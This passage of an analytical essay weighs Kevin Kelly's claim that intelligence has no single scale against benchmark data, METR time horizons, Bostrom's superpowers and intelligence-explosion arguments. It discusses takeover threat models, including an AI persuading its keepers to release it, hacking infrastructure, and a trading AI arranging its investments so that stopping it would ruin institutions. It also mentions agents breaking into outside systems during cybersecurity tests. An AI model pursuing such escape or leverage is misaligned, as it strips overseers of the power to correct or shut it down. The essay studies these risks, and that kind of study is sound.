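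A general factor also doesn't show why abilities rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the contingent world, Kelly would be right that intelligence has many separate parts, but developers could still build a machine that surpasses us in all of them if they kept paying to improve each one.

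A general factor also describes only the minds and tests it was derived from. *ADELE technical blog* notes that studies of language models have found one, two or three factors, and attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models and to limited sets of benchmarks. These models learn from overlapping text, and their developers try to raise the same scores, so a factor they share may not extend to other kinds of minds.

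The single index fails once humans are included. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, compares models with nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single number can reproduce both orderings, so the lab used four. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge, but experts still scored higher on abstract puzzles.

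The positions of the human groups are uncertain. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. To get a stable result, it also had to assume that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis. That assumption is the kind of comparison Felten made about centre fielders, and it needs no single scale.

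### One-number measures of AI

Kelly argued in 2017 that we have no metric for intelligence. Researchers now have several for AI. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, on which models score higher if they do better on harder tests. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in the hours a human expert would need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

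The time horizon provides the kind of evidence Kelly could not get in 2017, when he asked experts for signs of exponential gains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The trend's doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

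A tenfold longer time horizon also doesn't always represent the same improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point about the Epoch index. The index's intervals depend on modelling assumptions, so equal differences in score need not mean equal differences in capability, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130.

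Kelly's remark is thus out of date for language models, which researchers can now usefully rank on tasks people care about. It still holds for the universal metric he had in mind. METR's horizon is based on software tasks, so we can't use it to judge whether a dog that reads faces well is smarter than a crow that uses tools.

### Where the best models still fall short

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, includes tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

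In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. But when Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals in *TASTE*, the best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test on three newer models that November, and two scored near chance and one below it. The lower scores might reflect a trade-off between abilities, but with 92 pairs, luck alone typically moves a score by about five percentage points.

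A simpler explanation for the gap is how models are currently trained. Developers have improved models at mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. This works best when a computer can check the answer, and is much harder to apply to a choice between research directions. If this is the cause, better training methods could reduce the weakness without making the models worse at mathematics.

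For now, the best AI systems are more like machine A than machine B, at least when compared with experts. This might not be true when they are compared with an ordinary person, since most people would probably do no better than chance at choosing between technical safety proposals. Kelly's prediction that no one entity will do "all we do better" therefore depends partly on whether "we" means a typical person or the best human in each field.

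## Whether the risk arguments need a single scale

Kelly's essay doesn't separate two arguments made by people who worry about superintelligence. One is that a sufficiently capable system would have power over people, and the other is that such a system could arrive quickly, through an intelligence explosion. The argument about power doesn't need a single scale, because a machine wouldn't have to surpass people at everything to take control from them. The argument about speed does need at least one quantity that grows.

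### What the chimpanzee example shows

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, concedes part of Kelly's case in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He agrees that it is meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with that of Google's search engine. A machine might still exceed us on every relevant dimension, but Russell thinks Kelly's argument fails even without that assumption. Chimpanzees, he writes, probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet in Russell's view chimpanzees survive only because we allow it.

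The claim about memory is less certain than Russell suggests. In 2007 Inoue and Matsuzawa reported on a young chimpanzee called Ayumu, who saw five numerals on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. He then had to press the squares in numerical order, and got about 79% of trials right. None of nine humans came close, but Ayumu had practised for many sessions and they had not. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice.

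In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the task into an online game that about 170 people played. With five numerals, 66 players came within 5% of Ayumu's score, though the game was slightly easier because its numerals always ran from 1 without gaps. With nine numerals, the best player succeeded on only 18% of trials, whereas Matsuzawa had reported about 80% for chimpanzees with eight. Ayumu may therefore be better than people at remembering where many symbols were after a brief glimpse.

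That is a narrow skill, and humans do better on other tests of working memory (holding information in mind while using it). Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) reviewed these tests in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items, against about seven for adult humans. They judged chimpanzees to be similar to children of four or five. In a 2019 experiment that required little training, chimpanzees performed more like seven-year-olds, according to Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*.

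Russell's argument holds however the memory question is resolved. If chimpanzees do beat us at something, that advantage has not protected them. If they don't, we equal or surpass them in every ability, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" has a clear meaning even on Kelly's terms. Russell would then need another example of an animal that surpasses us in one ability and is still at our mercy. Kelly's own example of the squirrel would serve, since its memory for acorns does not stop people from cutting down the woods where it lives.

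Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the book from which Russell drew his article, admired the reply for showing that Kelly's argument proves too much. But the reply shows less about machines, because it leaves open which abilities give one species power over another. *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's notes on chapter 6 of Bostrom's book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection that Bostrom credits human power to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity, although a much larger earlier increase had no such effect. Davis asks what follows if a supercomputer is to us as an elephant is to a mouse. A participant in the discussion suggested that our power comes from passing on knowledge, which might depend on specific skills for storing and communicating it. If so, a machine could gain power without surpassing us in everything, but we couldn't infer its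 power from its overall intelligence.

### Six skills instead of a score

Bostrom makes a similar point in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*. He writes that if we somehow learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might have special-purpose algorithms for solving IQ questions and less general intelligence than an ordinary adult. He therefore lists six strategically important tasks instead of using a score.

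| Skill | What a system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning human support, or persuading its keepers to release it |
| Hacking | Seizing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance systems |
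| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence and hardware |

Bostrom says a system that sufficiently excels at one of these tasks has a "superpower". Grace takes this to mean substantially exceeding the rest of civilisation combined at that task. A full superintelligence would have all six superpowers, but Bostrom leaves open whether a system could have only some of them for long. A large collective of human-like minds might be enormously productive but still plan badly. An engineering AI might design molecular machines and do little else, though it might need much wider abilities to interpret requests and deal with unexpected bugs.

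This passage answers Kelly more directly than the three forms of superintelligence in chapter 3. Those forms are ways for a mind to be better, and quality superintelligence still requires a standard for "better". In chapter 6 the standard is success at particular tasks, so nobody has to decide how to weigh memory against deduction. The reader who commented on Felten's baseball example was right that minds in general have no game that determines which skills matter, but a struggle for control does determine this, because only some skills help a system win.

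Bostrom does not show that the six items on his list are the right ones, and each combines several abilities. Strategizing, for example, includes planning, forecasting and setting priorities, so a system could be good at one part and poor at another. He also returns to something like a single scale in the same chapter, when he suggests that a superintelligent AI might be smart in the sense that an average person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm.

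### What grows in an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. The resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

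Good's definition compares machines with people one activity at a time, so it does not need a single scale, but his conclusion is harder to state without one. A machine could design a successor that was better at most things but worse at designing machines, and successive improvement would then stall. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks the most natural reading of Good assumes that general intelligence is a clear concept and that each generation has more of it.

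Bostrom makes the quantity explicit in chapter 4, with an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose recalcitrance is a constant, *k*, and an AI of intelligence *I* does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power equals *I*. Then its intelligence grows exponentially, at the rate *I*/*k*.

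In Bostrom's faster example, recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so the system gets easier to improve as it gets smarter. A constant human effort, *c*, at first doubles its intelligence every 18 months. At the crossover, the system's own contribution equals the human one. Bostrom adds it from then on, so intelligence grows at a rate of (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, intelligence rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and the formula reaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration and notes that physical limits would intervene.

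Kelly's objection is strong here. Adding human effort (*c*) to machine intelligence (*I*) requires measuring both in the same unit, and a thousandfold increase makes sense only if the scale has a true zero. A comparison by dominance gives only an order, so it cannot supply these numbers.

The philosopher David Chalmers offered a fix in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Instead of general intelligence, his argument can use a capacity, G, for which increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to build systems with G. Other capacities that matter to us, H, must also rise with G, though they can rise much more slowly. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate for G, and H could be hacking or strategizing. In an invented example, if each doubling of G raised H by only 10%, ten doublings would multiply G by 1,024 and H by about 2.6.

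Bostrom comes close to this in chapter 6. He writes that a seed AI, an early AI that improves itself, mainly needs to be easy to improve and good at amplifying intelligence. It might start out strong in programming and poor with people, then develop social skills later. On this version, H does not have to rise automatically with G, because the AI could work on H deliberately.

| Version | What has to grow | What it must show about different abilities |
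|---|---|---|
| Good | Performance at every intellectual activity | Each generation gets better at designing machines as well as at other things |
| Bostrom's equation | One level of intelligence | Abilities rise together closely enough for one number to represent them |
| Chalmers | One capacity that improves itself | The other capacities that matter rise at least somewhat with it |
| Bostrom's seed AI | Skill at amplifying intelligence | No automatic correlation, but this skill must be enough to build the missing abilities |

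Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and this general factor gives some support to the condition Chalmers sets. But developers were trying to raise all of those scores at once. The correlation might weaken if skill at AI research improved quickly while neither people nor machines worked on the other skills.

### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may approach the human level, but he asks what quantity could grow as much as an intelligence explosion requires. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what "intelligence" means in it, and why more of it should bring a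 proportional increase in the ability to design AI. Rejecting the figure means accepting that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, so exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in hardware.

Thorstad also finds Chalmers's evidence weak. Chalmers argued that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. This is a problem for an argument about intelligence, though not for one about design skill alone. But Thorstad also doubts that Turing's lead in design skill was small, or that his machines had any design skill.

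A single case from early computing also cannot show that progress would continue once researchers had made the easy discoveries. Thorstad cites economists' estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip makers kept up the pace of improvement only by spending far more on research.

Thorstad invited defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, at least for software tasks. But Fithian found that some tenfold extensions of the horizon are much easier than others, so a doubled horizon need not mean doubled skill. This matters because Chalmers's condition of proportionate increases needs a unit that means the same thing at every level, even when it concerns only one capacity.

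### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence on AI's capacity to improve itself comes from inside AI companies. METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

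By contrast, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed its latest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International (November 2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have been using the term loosely to mean any help AI gives in building its successors, or the situation may have changed since October.

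METR's finding is evidence that AI now contributes to its own improvement at one leading company. An explosion would need more than one doubling of the rate, because each gain in research skill would have to produce a further gain at least as large in proportion. Skill at AI research also has several parts. If AI speeds up coding but people still have to choose which experiments to run, their share of the work limits the total gain, as Amdahl's law limits a collective. Faster progress on well-specified tasks also does not show that strategizing or persuasion is improving at the same pace.

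### What uneven ability changes

Even if the risk arguments survive, many-dimensional intelligence makes it harder to say when a machine has become dangerous. The newsletter writer Daniel Reeves addressed this problem in AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* (2025), after discussing it with the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. Reeves defined AGI as the point when people can no longer identify ways that AI is less capable than humans. He compared finding that point to finding the exact day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, which is hard to identify even though it does eventually pass.

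Reeves then conceded that adult humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way, and said his argument did not need them to be. He is afraid of AI acquiring our kind of ability to reshape the world. That ability is a better criterion than his definition of AGI, because a system could acquire it while still having obvious deficiencies, and anyone waiting for all of them to disappear might wait too long.

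Reeves reported that he and Easwaran largely converged, but a comment below the post, apparently by Easwaran, describes a remaining disagreement. The commenter expects that AI systems, however skilled, will always do some things that look incredibly dumb and harm their own aims. The systems may learn to avoid their weak areas, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but one attempting something really big would end up facing tasks it was very bad at. The commenter thinks the risk is stranger as a result, but still there.

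Defenders could use such weaknesses if they found them in time and could force the system to rely on the weak ability. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried about an AI that was superhuman only at trading shares and used its profits to gain control elsewhere. Another replied that people would shut down the stock markets before they let a single trader become that dominant. The reply depends on people noticing what was happening, agreeing to act, and suffering less harm from closing the markets than from leaving them open. In *Superintelligence 6*, another participant imagined a trading AI that arranged its investments so that stopping it would ruin many powerful institutions.

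A system can also do damage well before it is superhuman overall. In 2026, AI agents broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (METR, August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*; Anthropic, September 2026, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). Chilson and Schwitzgebel may be right that AI will keep a strange mix of strengths and gaps, but the gaps do little to limit the harm a system can do with its strengths.

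### The time that experiments take

Kelly's point that thinking alone cannot replace experiments is a separate objection, because it would apply even if intelligence were a single scale and a machine stood far above us on it. He made a version of it before his 2017 essay. Grace noted in 2014 that he expected faster thought to speed up progress only modestly, because slower processes would hold it back. In terms of Bostrom's equation, he is claiming that recalcitrance would stay high.

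How much this slows a machine depends on what it is trying to do. Research on ageing has to wait for cells to age, and new chip factories take time to build. Experiments in AI run on computers and can be much quicker, though they still compete for computing power. Hacking and persuasion may require little new science, so this objection applies more to some of Bostrom's six skills than to others.

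Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a current form of the objection that concerns society more than laboratories. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

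Their argument is most convincing where AI needs people's cooperation. A hospital must change its procedures before a better diagnostic system can help many patients, but an AI that breaks into the hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for those changes. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat slow adoption as sufficient protection. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.
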